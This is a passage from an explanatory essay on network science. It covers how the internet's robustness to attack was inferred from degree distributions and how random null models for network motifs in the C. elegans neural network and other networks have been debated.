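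Each simulated network had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. When Albert and colleagues removed 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random, the average shortest path between the remaining nodes did not change. When they removed the 5% with the most links, it doubled. The results differed because random removal mostly takes out nodes with few links, which matter less for connecting the rest of the network. The network broke into small, disconnected pieces once they had removed about 18% of its nodes, starting with the most linked.

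They then ran the same test on a map of 6,209 domains, the separately run networks that make up the internet. Removing 2.5% of the domains at random had no effect on the average path length, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. They concluded that the internet withstands accidents well but is extremely vulnerable to deliberate attack.

### The same degrees in an engineered network

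A list of degrees shows that a network has hubs but not where they are. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, made this point with four small networks of routers, the machines that pass data along. All four have exactly the same list of degrees. To compare them, Doyle and colleagues multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each link and added up the results:

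s = Σ dᵢdⱼ.

The score is s divided by its highest possible value for the same list of degrees. A score near 1 means that hubs link to other hubs. The score also measures how likely the usual random methods are to generate a network, because those methods tend to join hubs together.

The network with the highest possible score could carry about 4.9 billion bits per second in total. A network modelled on Abilene, the American academic network, scored only 0.34 but could carry 576 billion bits per second with the same router technology, almost 120 times as much.

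The difference comes from engineering limits. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so engineers combine many users' traffic near the edge of the network and carry it over a few fast links. The hubs are therefore at the edge, where they serve local users, and the central routers have few links. In the network with the highest score, all traffic passes through central hubs, which quickly become overloaded.

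The two networks also respond differently to attack. Removing a hub from the engineered network disconnects only the low-speed users attached to it. Removing central routers with few links does the most harm, but the network still works because traffic can take another route. Even after substantial damage, the engineered network carries more traffic than the intact hub-centred network.

Doyle and colleagues tested how unusual the engineered network was by repeatedly picking two links and swapping their ends, which leaves all the degrees unchanged. The network's capacity soon collapsed. The same procedure hardly improved the hub-centred network, so random sampling of networks with these degrees would almost never produce one like Abilene. Rare networks could also perform poorly, as did a badly designed chain of routers that scored 0.33. Random sampling did not select for networks that could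 carry traffic within technical and economic limits.

This shows that a list of degrees is not enough to infer that the internet is fragile, but it is less decisive against Albert and colleagues' measurements, which concerned links between domains rather than between routers. In an online discussion among network operators, sgorman1 (2005) accepted in *Re: The Internet is not scale-free* that the scale-free model had failed, but had not yet seen a refutation of the empirical work. However, that work measured only whether paths existed and how long they were, not how much traffic the remaining links could carry.

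*Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* later compared three domain-level maps with several sets of randomised networks and found that degrees alone do not determine robustness at that level either. Clustering and the links among hubs also mattered. Yet in 2019, *Towards attack tolerant networks* still credited Albert and colleagues with showing that the internet's router network is vulnerable to targeted attacks, a claim their data never supported.

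### Counting patterns against a random background

Exchanging the ends of links is also a common way to test whether a network contains more of some pattern than chance would produce. It resembles constructing an orbit, in which rewards move between states while the list of rewards stays the same. In *Network Motifs*, Milo and colleagues (2002) used it to look for motifs, which are small patterns of links that occur much more often in a real network than in randomised versions of it. Their randomised networks kept the number of incoming and outgoing links at every node. When testing four-node patterns, they also kept the number of each three-node pattern.

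One of the motifs was the feed-forward loop, in which X links to Y, Y links to Z, and X also links directly to Z. Milo and colleagues counted 125 of these loops among 252 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, compared with an average of 90 in randomised versions of the network (standard deviation 10). They also found the motif in gene networks and electronic circuits, and suggested that it helps process information, for instance by filtering out brief signals.

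Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that neurons mostly connect to nearby neurons, while the randomised networks ignore distance. If X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, then X is probably close to Z, so triangles are common even if nothing favours them. They placed 900 nodes on a grid and linked them at random, making links more likely between closer nodes. Three of the worm's motifs were also significant in this network, although neither evolution nor design had shaped it.

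The size of this effect can be calculated from formulas in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, by Milo's co-authors Itzkovitz and Alon. Suppose N nodes lie on a flat grid, and the chance of a link between two nodes falls with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of R grid steps. If links are sparse, the network has about N/(6πR²) times as many triangles as a randomised version. With R = 3, that is about five times as many for 900 nodes and 53 times as many for 9,000, even though the wiring around each node follows the same rule in both networks.

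Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also grew two networks by preferential attachment. Feed-forward loops were significantly more common than in the randomised networks when links always ran from older nodes to newer ones, and significantly less common when the direction of each link was random. Someone applying the original test would have concluded that evolution favoured the loop in the first network and disfavoured it in the second. *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks* (2016) warns that ignoring a network's hierarchy or its division into blocks can also produce false motifs.

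### The reply, and a test with two backgrounds

Milo's group published a reply alongside the comment. *Motif Abundances in Protein Structure Networks* (Stacey, 2005) summarises the reply's argument that the grid networks also contain motifs that real networks lack.

The three links of a triangle can point in eight combinations of directions. Two of these form a feedback loop, which runs from X to Y to Z and back to X, and the other six form feed-forward loops. Itzkovitz and Alon calculate that if distance alone decides which nodes have links, there should be one feedback loop for every three feed-forward loops. They count 40 feed-forward loops and no feedback loops among the worm's strong connections. If each triangle independently had a one-in-four chance of being a feedback loop, the probability of finding none among 40 would be about 1 in 100,000.

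Closeness alone therefore does not explain the worm's motifs. But feedback loops are also impossible if all links run in one direction along the body, and links plausibly tend to do this because sensory neurons are mostly in the head. Itzkovitz and Alon found that a model with this rule matched several ratios in the worm's full network, although it could not produce the many pairs of neurons that connect in both directions. The model did not fit the strong connections, where two patterns of four neurons that should have been almost equally common occurred in a ratio of 0.08 to 1.

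Itzkovitz and Alon inferred that biological function had also shaped the strong connections. They may be right, but ruling out two random models does not rule out others. Experiments on gene networks give more direct evidence about function, because they show that particular motifs can generate pulses or speed up a cell's response. *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* (2008) found that common patterns occur about equally often in several biological networks and the corresponding random ones, and it questions whether frequency is evidence of selection at all.

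The choice of background still matters in recent work on the worm. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) kept all 3,638 connections in place and studied how excitatory and inhibitory connections combine into patterns. They generated 1,000 random networks with each of two methods. The first reassigns neurotransmitters, the chemicals that neurons use as signals, and then uses the receiving neuron's receptors to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits it. The second shuffles the excitatory, inhibitory and unknown labels among the connections.

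| Comparison networks | Patterns unusually common | Patterns unusually rare |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotransmitters reassigned | 38 | 9 |
| Labels shuffled | 147 | 148 |

When Szilagyi and colleagues also counted patterns contained within larger ones, two patterns were significantly common in the first comparison but significantly rare in the second.

They prefer reassigning neurotransmitters to shuffling labels because it respects the biology. Shuffling can give a neuron an inhibitory input for which it has no receptor, and it ignores that a neuron's outgoing connections all depend on the neurotransmitters it releases. Some of the extra patterns may appear only because shuffling ignores these constraints. But reassigning neurotransmitters produces more connections of unknown type and fewer excitatory ones than the real worm has. Neither method is neutral, and choosing between them requires knowing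 how a connection comes to be excitatory or inhibitory.
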